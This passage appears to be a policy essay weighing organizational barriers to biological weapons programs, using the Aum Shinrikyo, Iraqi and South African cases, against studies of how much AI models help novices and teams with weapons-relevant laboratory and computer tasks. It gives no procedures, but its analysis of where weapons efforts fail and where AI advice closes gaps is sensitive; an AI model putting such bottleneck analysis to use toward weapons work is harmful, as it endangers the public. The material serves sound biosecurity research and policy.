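Governments backed most of the programs described so far, and the largest programs employed tens of thousands of people. A terrorist group or a small covert program has far fewer people to coordinate, which ought to make its work easier, but it also has to hide. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argued in 2012 that the factors that held back the large programs also held back South Africa's program and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. She added that secrecy makes these problems worse because it restricts the spread of knowledge.

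### What secrecy costs

The simplest way to keep a project secret is to tell each person only part of it. In the Soviet program, this kept people from learning from one another. A very small group can avoid this problem because a dozen people can all know the whole project, but secrecy still hinders it in other ways.

Civilian scientists who get stuck can ask a colleague at another university, hire someone who has done the work before, or have reviewers check a draft for mistakes. Members of a secret group can't do any of this without risking exposure. The Manhattan Project was secret too, but it had so many experts that a physicist at Los Alamos could get a second opinion without leaving the site. How much secrecy hinders a group therefore depends on how much expertise the group already has. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley writes in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons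 Policy* that most covert programs start with little or no relevant expertise.

Secrecy also affects whom a group recruits. Suppose each person who learns of a project has a 2 percent chance of exposing it. With ten people, the chance of exposure is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 percent, and with fifty it is about 64 percent. A cautious leader will keep the group small and choose people he trusts. But if one candidate in fifty has the right skills and one in fifty is trustworthy, and the two qualities are unrelated, only one in 2,500 has both. These figures are invented, but they show why leaders who insist on loyalty often have to settle for less competence.

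Loyal members may also withhold bad news because they don't want to contradict the leader or are afraid to. Egert's review in Eden and colleagues lists decisions driven by fear and violence among the causes of failure in Iraq and South Africa, along with political leaders who were ignorant at best and delusional at worst. When members hide failures, the group loses most of the benefit of trying again, which was large in the earlier ten-stage example.

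A secret group may also have to stop whenever it thinks somebody is watching. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley cites Iraq, the Soviet Union and Aum Shinrikyo as evidence that the prospect of an inspection or a police visit can lead a program to suspend work, move its equipment and perhaps destroy documents. She therefore thinks inspections are useful even when they catch nobody. Moving does lasting damage because know-how is partly tied to a place. Egert reports that Aum lost some of its tacit knowledge when it moved from Tokyo to Mount Fuji for security reasons.

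Secrecy can protect a weapons program from detection while also making it bad at learning. Cross and Carus (2025), in *Is a biological weapons arms race on the horizon*, point out that Western governments seem to have had no idea how large Japan's wartime biological program was, and that American intelligence grossly underestimated the Soviet one. Outsiders can therefore infer very little about how well a program is doing from their failure to detect it.

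### Aum Shinrikyo

The best-documented terrorist attempt to make biological weapons was by the cult Aum Shinrikyo. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2011) draws on interviews and correspondence with former leaders. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* summarizes the findings and adds others, but it is not an independent check because Bleek worked on the early stages of the same study. He says that apparently nobody had questioned the leaders in detail about the biological work before, because the Japanese authorities cared more about the chemical weapons, which had hurt people. Some of those interviewed were on death row, and all were recalling events from at least fifteen years earlier.

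The cult grew out of a yoga studio that Shoko Asahara founded in Tokyo in the mid-1980s. It had about 4,000 members in 1989. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members and some two dozen properties in Japan, as well as offices in three other countries. It could spend millions of dollars on weapons. Asahara first taught that his followers could avert an apocalypse, then that only they would survive it. After the cult spent millions of dollars on a parliamentary election in 1990 and won very few votes, he seems to have decided to bring the apocalypse about.

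The cult had many members but relied on very few of them for its most secret work. About a dozen members of Asahara's inner circle carried out the attacks, while ordinary members helped staff the production sites, probably often without knowing what the sites were for. The head of the biological program had a degree in agricultural and veterinary medicine and had done doctoral work in virology. He was well qualified by the standards of terrorist groups, but Bleek notes that he had no practical experience with bacteria, which the program worked on.

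Violence held the inner circle together. In 1989 the cult killed a disillusioned member who was trying to leave, and later that year a lawyer who represented members' families, along with his wife and baby son. Bleek thinks such crimes made it hard for the participants to consider leaving, because they were now guilty too. The leaders could count on each other's loyalty, but they had no easy way to recruit better scientists or refuse a bad order.

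Fear of a police raid disrupted the cult's biological program more than police investigation did. The program began in 1990. Its product had no effect on laboratory animals, but members released it in public anyway, and nobody seems to have fallen ill. That autumn, the police arrested three leaders for buying land fraudulently. The police did not know that the cult was building a chemical weapons plant on that land, but the leaders assumed that a raid was coming and dismantled their chemical and biological facilities. Asahara revived the biological program in 1992, apparently on a whim. Members released more in 1993, again without known victims. Neighbors complained about the smell from one release and the police took samples, but nobody tested them until after the cult's subway attack in 1995.

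Asahara also kept changing his goals. At various times, the cult looked into earthquake machines, giant mirrors in space and uranium prospecting in Australia. In *Aum Shinrikyo's Nuclear and Chemical Weapons Development Efforts*, Nehorayoff, Ash and Smith (2016) studied the cult's other weapons projects and blamed similar faults: unchecked fantastical thinking, ideological constraints and capricious leadership.

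It is less clear which part of the organizational argument the Aum case supports. Spelling, summarizing Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book in Eden and colleagues, reports that she considers certain agents neither very expensive nor very difficult to acquire, and places the main difficulty in the later stages. Bleek thinks that obtaining a dangerous agent is probably the greatest obstacle, and that Aum most likely never overcame it. If he is right, the cult's failure is little evidence about systems integration, because the cult had no dangerous agent to integrate. The case does support the broader claim that a badly run group cannot learn from failure, since the leaders carried on despite evidence that their product was harmless. But Bleek also believes that several other obstacles would have stopped the cult even if it had obtained a dangerous agent, so better management might not have been enough.

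Aum's chemical program had the same leader, secrecy and pool of recruits as its biological program. On March 20, 1995, members released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,500, according to Zanders (2016), in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*. Bad organization alone therefore can't explain why the biological program harmed nobody. Danzig's explanation was that growing bacteria requires a hands-on feel, whereas a person with the right training in chemistry can follow a recipe. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) reports that he said this at the launch of his study. His explanation fits Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's view that living organisms demand more tacit knowledge. It also means that a group with delusional leadership can still kill people when the technical work suits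 its members' training.

### Iraq and South Africa

Cross and Carus count only about two dozen countries with organized biological weapons programs since 1900. Most of these programs employed fewer than 100 people and never had effective weapons, so a group with Aum's money and membership was not obviously worse off than a typical state program. But a state can protect its scientists from the police and draw on its universities and industries.

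Iraq's government started biological weapons work in the 1970s, let it lapse, then restarted it in the mid-1980s and continued until the Gulf War of 1991. Hymans noted that the regime pushed out reasonably good scientists in favor of Ba'ath Party loyalists, which makes the program the clearest example of choosing loyalty over competence. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley attributes the program's failure to this lack of expertise, violent political interference, repeated interruptions, secrecy and a poor structure.

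She also says that Iraq never produced a working weapon. In 1995, however, Iraq admitted to United Nations inspectors that it had filled bombs and missile warheads with biological agents before the war. Both statements can be true, since a filled warhead may not work and Iraq never used one. But a program that was filling warheads within about six years of its restart had gone well beyond the early stages. Hymans sums up her view of the three smaller programs as "utter failures", which seems too harsh for Iraq. The filled warheads may help explain why Kampani thought Iraq's biological program did better than its nuclear one.

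South Africa's program, Project Coast, had the opposite management problem. It began in 1981 under Wouter Basson, a military doctor, and ended in the 1990s as apartheid collapsed. According to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, Basson used his freedom from outside control to enrich himself. A South African court acquitted him in 2002 of charges including fraud and murder, so this remains her judgment and not a proven crime. If she is right, secrecy probably helped him, because few people knew enough about the work to question how he spent the money.

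Hymans disputes that Project Coast failed. Its main task was to supply assassination weapons, and death squads linked to the apartheid government used them extensively. He accepts that the program might not have been able to achieve anything grander, but argues that a government with grander goals would have set up a different program. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's reply to the reviewers does not address this point. She could answer that ambitious governments often choose bad structures too, as the Soviet Union did. But if the South African government never asked for a weapon of mass killing, the fact that Project Coast didn't produce one is poor evidence that its organization prevented it from doing so.

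This could apply to many small programs. Cross and Carus write that most programs after the Second World War belonged to intelligence and security services and concentrated on assassination. An analyst who judges such a program by whether it produced battlefield weapons will consider it a failure, but the officials who funded it may have been satisfied.

### Attacks that needed less organization

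Two attacks in the United States suggest that a group, or one person, can cause serious harm without a weapons program of any size. In the first, in 1984, followers of the guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh, who had a commune in Oregon, deliberately caused an outbreak of food poisoning in the hope of keeping voters away from a local election. The outbreak made 751 people ill but killed no one, and the group did not win the election. Egert suggested that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley should have covered the case in her book. She replied that the group had used a crude agent to cause localized contamination and had not developed a biological weapon as she defines it.

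In 2001 somebody mailed letters containing anthrax spores to American journalists and members of Congress, killing five people and making 17 others ill. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a researcher at the US Army's laboratory at Fort Detrick, had acted alone. He died before he could stand trial, and a National Research Council committee later found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the spores came from.

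If the FBI was right, Ivins did not need to build an organization because he already worked in one. He had its equipment and materials, and years of practice among colleagues who did similar work. His case roughly fits the organizational argument, but it also means that the barrier offers little protection against insiders. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) use a bomb built by a Norwegian ultranationalist to argue that tacit knowledge matters less than scholars suppose, even for outsiders.

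| Case | Apparent goal | Result | A biological weapon by Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's definition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aum's biological program | mass killing | no known victims | no |
| Aum's subway attack | mass killing | 13 dead, more than 5,500 injured | not applicable, because the weapon was chemical |
| Iraq's biological program | military weapons | filled bombs and warheads, never used | no |
| Project Coast | mainly assassination | weapons that death squads used | no |
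| Rajneeshees | fewer voters in a local election | 751 ill, no deaths | no |
| Anthrax letters | disputed | 5 dead, 17 ill | not discussed in her reply |

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley reasonably focuses on mass casualties, the danger that most worries governments, but her definition sets no number of casualties and does not say how far contamination must spread before it stops being localized. Many hospitals would call the Oregon attack, which made more than 700 people ill, a mass-casualty event. The cases in the table suggest that the organizational barrier is high for anyone who wants to kill thousands of people with a biological weapon, but much lower for assassination, disruption or terror. Cross and Carus also expect future use to be mainly assassination, sabotage and similar covert acts.

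### Failure or lack of interest?

Egert admires Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's framework but thinks it fits terrorist groups less well than states. Terrorists constantly weigh the time, cost and likely effect of different kinds of attack, and he asks why they would spend years on a biological weapon that may never work when ordinary explosives are cheap and available now. A gunman killed 49 people at an Orlando nightclub in 2016, almost ten times as many as the anthrax letters killed. If most groups never seriously try to make biological weapons, the small number of successful attacks does not show how hard the weapons are to make.

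She largely accepts this. She says that Aum operated more like a state than most terrorist groups do, because it had money and a stable base, and that groups fighting a war or constantly on the run may face obstacles her book does not cover. She adds that conventional weapons may offer such groups so much more for their effort that they should not bother with biological ones. So she and Egert both expect few biological attacks by terrorists, but for different reasons. The difference would matter if the work became easier, because a group held back by difficulty might then go ahead, while one that prefers bombs might still choose bombs.

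The two explanations are hard to separate because a group's interest in biological weapons depends partly on how hard it thinks they are to make. After his scientists' repeated failures, Asahara came to suspect that American warnings that biological weapons were easy to make were a trick to waste terrorists' time. Ayman al-Zawahiri, then al-Qaeda's deputy leader, wrote that his group had considered such weapons because its enemies kept saying they were simple to make.

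Cross and Carus raise the same problem for states. The number of countries with offensive programs peaked in the late 1970s at no more than ten, and only Japan used the weapons on a large scale in war, in China. They conclude that governments have mostly avoided these weapons because they see little military value in them, and that this matters more than the moral taboo. On their reading, many programs were small because nobody wanted much from them. Some even began with a scientist's enthusiasm, and their backers looked for a military purpose afterwards.

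That challenges the organizational explanation, but the evidence for it is also thin. Cross and Carus admit that in most cases we do not know why a government started a program, since the decisions were secret. They infer that the weapons had little value largely from how rarely states used them, but states might also have held back because they feared retaliation or because their programs never produced anything reliable. In the last case, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley would say that the weapons had little value because the work was difficult. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to know how hard each government tried, and staff numbers are only a rough guide to that.

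The record is also incomplete. Cross and Carus say that covert use against a regime's internal enemies has usually gone undetected, and that the public learned of the known cases mostly through disclosures years later. Scholars have therefore probably missed some successful small programs. They are much less likely to have missed a successful attack that killed thousands of people, because an outbreak on that scale would be hard to overlook even if nobody knew who had caused it.

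For terrorists who seek mass casualties, the argument rests heavily on Aum. Lack of interest can't explain the cult's failure, since it kept trying for several years despite repeated disappointments. Egert's point still applies in part, because the cult eventually turned to chemical weapons. A single case also can't support a precise estimate. Even if groups with Aum's resources had a one in three chance of success, a single attempt would probably fail. Bleek blames the cult's bungling about as much as the difficulty of the task, and warns that a later group might be less inept.

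## What have tests of AI help with weapons-related work measured?

Whether AI could make a future group more competent than Aum depends on the kind of help it gives. Researchers measure that help as uplift, meaning how much better people do a task with an AI system than with the help they would otherwise have, usually an internet search. The result depends on who the people are, which stage of the work they attempt and what the comparison group can use. Uplift can mean that a beginner answers more questions correctly with a chatbot or that a team of specialists finishes a project sooner, but it is hard to predict one result from the other.

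RAND, an American research organization, ran one of the early exercises and published it in 2024. Small teams planned a biological attack, some with a chatbot and some with only the internet, and the judges found no significant difference between the two groups' plans. AI models have improved so much since then that the finding is now mainly of historical interest. Unlike most later studies, the exercise tested teams, but they only had to write a plan.

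### A trial with beginners in a real laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest hands-on test so far. In the summer of 2025, the researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Half came from biological fields. Over eight weeks, the participants worked on tasks that stand in for the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the leading AI models of the time as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

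The participants worked alone, and nobody taught them the techniques. The researchers blocked email and messaging so that participants could not ask for help. Participants could try each task as often as they liked.

Four people with AI (5.2 percent) and five without it (6.6 percent) completed the three core tasks. That difference could easily be chance, but with only nine successes in all, the trial could also easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. Given how few people succeeded, they calculate that the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

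Measures of partial progress favored AI. In the cell-growing task, 69 percent of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55 percent of those without it, and the people with AI succeeded about six days sooner. The researchers divided the work into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. After seeing the results, they combined all the tasks in a statistical model. The estimated success rate on a typical task was about 1.4 times as high with AI as without it, with a 95 percent range of 0.74 to 2.62. The true effect could therefore be anything from cutting the success rate by about a quarter to more than doubling it.

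In the earlier ten-stage example, a gain of only 1.4 times at every stage made the whole project 29 times more likely to succeed, but the trial gives a reason to be careful about multiplying gains this way. Three tasks at 1.42 times each would give 1.42³, or about 2.9 times, for the core sequence, while the statistical model's estimate for that sequence is 1.32 times. The gains do not simply multiply because AI helped more with some tasks than with others, and people who are good at one task are probably good at the next.

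The trial did not test most of the organizational work. Hong and colleagues equipped and stocked the laboratory and divided the work into tasks with clear standards of success. For one task, they returned test results within a day. They acknowledge that the participants never joined the steps into a single workflow. Nine beginners succeeded without a teacher or colleagues, but they relied on an organization that other people had built. One of the researchers, writing for METR (2026), a group that tests AI systems, says the trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year.

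### Missing skill or bad advice?

The result surprised most specialists. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 47 experts in biosecurity and virology and 30 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions. According to Hong and colleagues, they predicted that 12 percent of people would complete the core tasks without AI and 27 percent with it. The forecasters overestimated both groups, but the one with AI by much more.

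Missing hands-on skill is one possible explanation. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which suggests that they learned more from watching someone do the work than from reading about it. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells, the only task with enough successes for this comparison. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to see it as less helpful, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

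The advice was also often wrong. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* quotes Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, as saying the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, with colleagues from RAND and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, examined the AI group's transcripts and notebooks. One task began with a choice participants could make entirely at a computer. Sixty people reached that choice, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as having chosen correctly. The notebooks showed that only 29 began their last attempt with a choice that could have worked. Twelve of those 29 succeeded, or 41 percent. Dividing the same 12 by 56 gives 21 percent, which makes the hands-on work look much harder than it may have been.

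If the other 31 had chosen correctly and then done equally well in the laboratory, about 25 of the 77 people with AI would have completed the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because people who notice bad advice may also be better at laboratory work. But a large part of the failure in this task could still have come from the models.

This fits Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's warning that beginners cannot tell a sound instruction from a faulty one. It also means the barrier will weaken if the instructions improve, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. Nobody seems to have published a laboratory trial with 2026 models, so we don't know how much better advice would help beginners.

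### Larger gains at a computer

AI helps beginners much more when they only have to solve problems on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest problems. Participants with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 percent range 2.63 to 6.87). Experts without AI took four of the eight sets of problems, and the beginners with AI outscored them on three of those.

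The comparison with experts is less impressive because the experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the beginners had ample time. Some of the beginners, though new to biology, also had experience testing language models.

The difference between 4.16 times and 1.4 times does not measure tacit knowledge, because the two studies used different people and tasks, and one counted correct answers while the other counted finished work. But both used models of about the same generation, so better AI cannot explain the larger gain in the computer-based study.

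Zhang and colleagues also found that AI models working alone often did better than beginners who used them. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 troubleshooting questions, leading experts scored 22 percent, beginners with AI scored 28 percent, and the latest models alone scored 55 to 61 percent, about as well as teams of top virologists, according to Hindustan Times. Beginners could gain a lot by learning to use the models better. Until they do, a model's own score is a poor guide to what a person will achieve with it.

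Many tests have no human user. OpenAI, for example, has given its models multiple-choice questions about tacit knowledge and troubleshooting. Such a test can cover only know-how that someone can write down, since the examiner has to write the correct answer. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, introduces a benchmark closer to daily laboratory work. AI agents interpret raw data from 100 routine tasks, including the kind of ambiguous evidence that published papers tend to leave out. Reading such evidence correctly would help people notice failures, which mattered a great deal in the ten-stage example. But the agents do not carry out the experiments or have to convince colleagues that something has gone wrong.

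### Can the necessary know-how be put into words?

Brent and McKelvey argue that safety assessors have a false sense of security because they trust tacit knowledge to be a barrier to building weapons. They list the elements that make a technical project succeed, drawing on the case of the Norwegian bomber, who carried out demanding technical work, and on past efforts to document work with viruses. They say that a language model can describe these elements in words. After conversations with three AI models from 2024, they also concluded that the models could already guide a motivated person toward a biological weapon. They think companies need benchmarks that cover each element, because existing ones miss much of what a model can do for a user.

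Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues against this kind of reasoning in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*. She objects to narrow definitions of tacit knowledge and to assessments that stop at the first stage, and she argues that no single person can have all the necessary know-how. She accepts that AI may help experts find out why an experiment failed, but they would still have to test the answer in a laboratory.

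The two sides are partly discussing different achievements. Brent and McKelvey's main example is one determined person who completed a difficult task. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley considers everything a group needs to turn an agent into a weapon that can cause mass casualties. One person's success at a difficult task doesn't show that anyone could build such a weapon.

The bomber's success disproves the claim that demanding technical work always requires a team. He had nobody to coordinate and no superior to fear, so working alone may have helped him. But he made an explosive, and Danzig's comparison of Aum's two programs suggests that a trained person can follow a recipe more easily in chemistry than in biology. He is also known because he succeeded. Nobody has counted the people who tried similar work and gave up, so his case cannot show how likely success was.

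The conversations with AI models are also limited evidence, because an expert can check from a transcript whether the instructions are accurate but not whether a beginner could carry them out. Hong and colleagues came closer to testing this, using newer models, and most of their participants failed.

In the same trial, more than half of the beginners without AI learned to grow cells, although the researchers had expected this to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's claim that every form of tacit knowledge is necessary to replicate past work therefore looks too strong for basic laboratory tasks, even if it fits the Soviet plants.

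Jia, Bostock and Mak develop this objection in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, written for SecureBio. They rank laboratory skills by the time needed to learn them. Simple manual techniques take days with supervision and weeks without it, while learning to diagnose an unfamiliar failure takes years. They accept that expert judgment is a real barrier for beginners, but argue that critics overstate the whole barrier by lumping expert judgment together with basic skills. They also say that the simplest way to misuse biology requires only basic skills.

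Jia and colleagues' point about basic skills is convincing, and the trial supports it. However, most of their examples of people who learn quickly are students, who have teachers, equipment and colleagues. They also mention teenagers who have worked at home, but these teenagers have a harmless hobby and can ask for help openly. Their definitions include communal knowledge, but their ranking covers only what one person can learn, not how long a group needs to learn to work together.

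The disagreement therefore depends largely on how much work a particular kind of harm requires. If one person with basic skills could do it all, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument about teams and integration would offer little reassurance. But when a project needs many people and several stages, evidence that individuals can learn basic skills quickly shows only that part of the barrier can be overcome. None of these writers has tested a complete project to show which kinds of harm need a team.

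### Which users do the developers' thresholds cover?

AI companies use results like these to decide which safeguards a model needs. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google strengthened their precautions in 2025, when they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific training develop biological weapons.

Anthropic sets out separate thresholds for different users in its June 2026 system card (a report on a new model's abilities and risks) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Fable 5 is a version of the same underlying model as Mythos 5, with safeguards for general release.

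The lower threshold, CB-1, concerns known chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help individuals or groups with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. Anthropic says it is hard to be fully confident whether Mythos 5 reaches this threshold, but treats the model as if it does.

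The higher threshold, CB-2, concerns new weapons and much more capable users. A model reaches it if a well-resourced team could use the model in place of one of the world's few leading specialists and complete the whole path from design to use. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 does not reach this threshold, mainly because the model is weak at generating open-ended ideas and recovering from critical errors, but said the judgment was much less clear than for earlier models. Anthropic thought the model could probably speed up well-resourced expert teams working on new biological weapons and materially raise their chances of success, so it put new restrictions on advanced biology in the general release.

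Anthropic reached the same conclusions in later assessments. In July 2026, it treated Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. In September, it made the same judgment about Claude Mythos 5.1, with some uncertainty, and kept the biological safeguards it had used for Fable 5.

Anthropic's definition of CB-2 covers every stage of the work, since it requires that a team complete the whole path, but it treats scarce expertise as the main barrier to a new weapon. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that the Soviet program suffered more from bad organization than from scarce expertise. An AI system that helped such a program share results and coordinate its institutes could make it far more dangerous without replacing any leading specialist. That system might therefore stay below CB-2 as Anthropic words it.

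Another of Anthropic's thresholds concerns abilities closer to those of an organization. It applies to a model that can fully automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields that could threaten international security, including weapons development. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 does not reach it, based on evidence from the company's own AI research, where the model did not seem close to replacing senior staff and had not doubled the pace of progress. That evidence is relevant to whether AI can do the work of a research organization, but it does not come from a test of weapons work.

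### Has any test measured coordination?

In one of Anthropic's exercises for Mythos 5, six teams of two worked on a defensive problem in crop protection. Each team paired a biologist with an expert in using language models, and three of the biologists specialized in plant disease. After 16 hours, two of the three teams without a plant disease specialist had outscored all three teams with one. Anthropic takes this as a sign that access to the model canceled out the specialists' advantage.

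That may be right, but six teams is a very small sample. If all six had been equally good, the teams without specialists would still have had a one in five chance of taking the top two places. All six also used the model, so the test didn't measure how large the specialists' advantage would have been without it. Expert graders estimated that similar plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. This suggests a large saving of time, but no comparison team did the work without AI.

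In another exercise, ten chemists worked separately on plans, seven with the model and three with only the internet. The model helped people more the more expertise they already had, which is similar to Kremer's point that a skilled person is worth more among skilled colleagues. Their plans looked plausible on paper but ran into problems of scale that the model could not solve. The model also tended to lose track of earlier constraints during long sessions. This would matter especially in systems integration, where a decision at one stage limits the options at the next.

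| Test | Who worked | What they did | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 beginners, each alone | separate laboratory tasks | internet only |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 beginners | problems on a computer | internet only, plus experts without AI on four sets of problems |
| RAND's 2024 exercise | small teams | written plans | internet only |
| Anthropic's crop exercise | six pairs | written plans | teams with and without a specialist, all using AI |
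| Anthropic's chemistry exercise | ten chemists, each alone | written plans | internet only |

None of these tests measured whether AI helps people coordinate real work across stages. Hong and colleagues had people do real work, but alone and on separate tasks. The team exercises covered more stages, but only on paper, where nothing physically fails and nobody has a reason to hide a failure. Anthropic also ran an exercise with five teams of three, each dividing the work among a biologist, an operations expert and a skilled AI user. But a team of three has only three possible links between members, compared with 1,225 in a group of fifty. Short exercises also leave out most of what went wrong in the historical programs, including staff turnover, rivalry between institutes and fear of superiors.

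A proper test would be expensive because it would have to compare whole teams. Hong and colleagues needed about 75 people in each group to detect the large effect they expected. The same design with teams of five would need 150 teams, or 750 people, to detect a similar effect. METR adds that expert teams are harder to recruit than beginners, and that success is harder to define when the research is new. Researchers could avoid some of this difficulty by studying coordination on a harmless project, as long as it had several stages that depended on each other and lasted long enough for people to make mistakes, leave and hand work over to others.

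## Can AI systems do the work of teams and managers?

Software companies already run harmless projects of the kind such a test would need, with several stages, many people and work that changes hands. Studies of these companies, and of other firms and research groups, show two ways that AI could help an organization. It could make members better at their own jobs, so that the organization produces more. Or AI agents, which are systems that use tools to carry out tasks with many steps, could take over the managers' job of dividing the work, checking it and joining the pieces. A company can get the first kind of help without the second. Engineers who use AI to write code twice as fast, for example, still need somebody to decide what they should write and whether it fits together.

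### One person with AI against a pair

*The Cybernetic Teammate* describes an experiment at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble that tested whether AI could stand in for a colleague. In mid-2024, 791 employees each spent a day developing ideas, such as new products or packaging, for their own business units. Researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, with or without a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4. Each pair had one member from research and development and one from the commercial side. Experts graded the proposals without knowing who had written them or how.

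The results are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores spread around their average.

| Who worked | Gain in quality over one person without AI |
|---|---|
| A pair without AI | 0.24 |
| One person with AI | 0.37 |
| A pair with AI | 0.39 |

One person with AI did at least as well as a pair without it. Pairs with AI scored only about 0.15 higher than pairs without it, and that difference could be due to chance. Since AI helped pairs about 40 percent as much as it helped individuals, the researchers suggest that the other 60 percent of the individuals' gain came from AI doing what a colleague would have done. They call this split indicative, but it is very rough, because the true gain for pairs could plausibly be anywhere from slightly below zero to 0.4. Across that range, the share of the individuals' gain that came from AI replacing a colleague could be anywhere from all to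 none.

The experiment also suggests which part of teamwork AI replaced. Among people who worked alone without AI, research and development staff tended to propose technical solutions, while commercial staff tended to propose ideas about the market. With AI, this difference disappeared. Differences in how specialists frame a problem are one of the obstacles in Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's framework, and a chatbot seems to have removed that obstacle in this one-day experiment.

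AI did not improve people's judgment of their own ideas. Each person or pair wrote down five ideas and chose one to develop. Pairs without AI chose their best idea about half the time, compared with roughly 37 percent for people with AI. The proposals written with AI were still better because they started from better ideas. But a bad choice at the start does more harm in a long project than in a one-day workshop.

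Most of the participants didn't know each other, and they only had to produce a written proposal. Nobody had to build the product, hand it to another department or tell a superior that it had failed. The experiment also provides little evidence about coordinating groups larger than a pair. Newer models would probably help more than GPT-4 did, but repeating the experiment with them would still not test these parts of the work.

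### Twice the code, but not twice the reviewing

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers the goal of doubling their output within a year by using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks what happened, using the company's records from January 2024 to April 2026. It counts pull requests, which are sets of changes that a developer submits for colleagues to check before the changes are added to the main program.

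Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, so the company met its target. AI may not account for the whole increase, because output was also rising for reasons that affected everyone. After allowing for this, He and colleagues estimate that AI raised a typical user's output by about 46 percent. Developers produced about 12 percent more when they started using the tools, and the rest of the gain built up over months of use.

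The target was a count of pull requests, which anyone can raise by splitting work into smaller pieces, but developers don't seem to have done this. The typical pull request nearly doubled in length, and developers added features and bug fixes faster than they added routine maintenance. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain.

Review, the next stage, did not keep up. The whole company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests as before, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewed them, so the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. The share that any person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent. The typical reviewer still wrote comments on about three pull requests a month, but approved about twice as many as before without comment. Because there were more reviewers, the number of pull requests that got a written comment from a person rose by roughly two-thirds, but the total tripled,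 so the share with a comment fell from about 39 to 21 percent.

The company coped by having AI review the code as well. Automated review covered about 19 percent of pull requests at first and 84 percent by the end. The share of changes that undid earlier ones did not rise, which He and colleagues take as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. They warn that such measures miss some defects and do not show how hard the code will be to maintain.

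Review also spreads knowledge, because a person who checks a colleague's work learns how it functions. If fewer people read one another's code, fewer will know whom to ask when it breaks. He and colleagues did not measure this effect, but less review could weaken the company's transactive memory even while every count of output goes up.

AI helped much less with old code. Adopting it raised developers' output by 44 percent in collections of code the company had started since 2022, but by only 12 percent in older ones, and the smaller increase could be due to chance. The difference may be because old programs tend to depend on decisions that nobody wrote down. But newer code also uses more modern technology, so the age of the code may not be the cause. The company also put no limit on what its developers could spend on AI tools, and He and colleagues think its results are closer to an upper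 bound than to what a typical company should expect.

### From code to finished software

Even before the latest tools arrived, companies had good evidence that AI speeds up individual developers. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* combines experiments on 4,867 developers at three firms. Those who got an early tool that suggests code as they type completed 26 percent more tasks. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied what such gains lead to, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared people who adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier.

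They distinguish three generations of tools: tools that complete code, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone on an assigned task. The table gives the combined effect of all three.

| What Demirer and colleagues counted | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (sets of changes that a developer saves together) | 2.8 |
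| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits rose 180 percent, while releases rose 30 percent. The steep drop at the top of the table probably means less than it seems to, because an AI tool can write many lines where a person would write few. The drop from pull requests to releases is more informative, because between those stages people have to review changes, decide what belongs in the product and prepare it for users.

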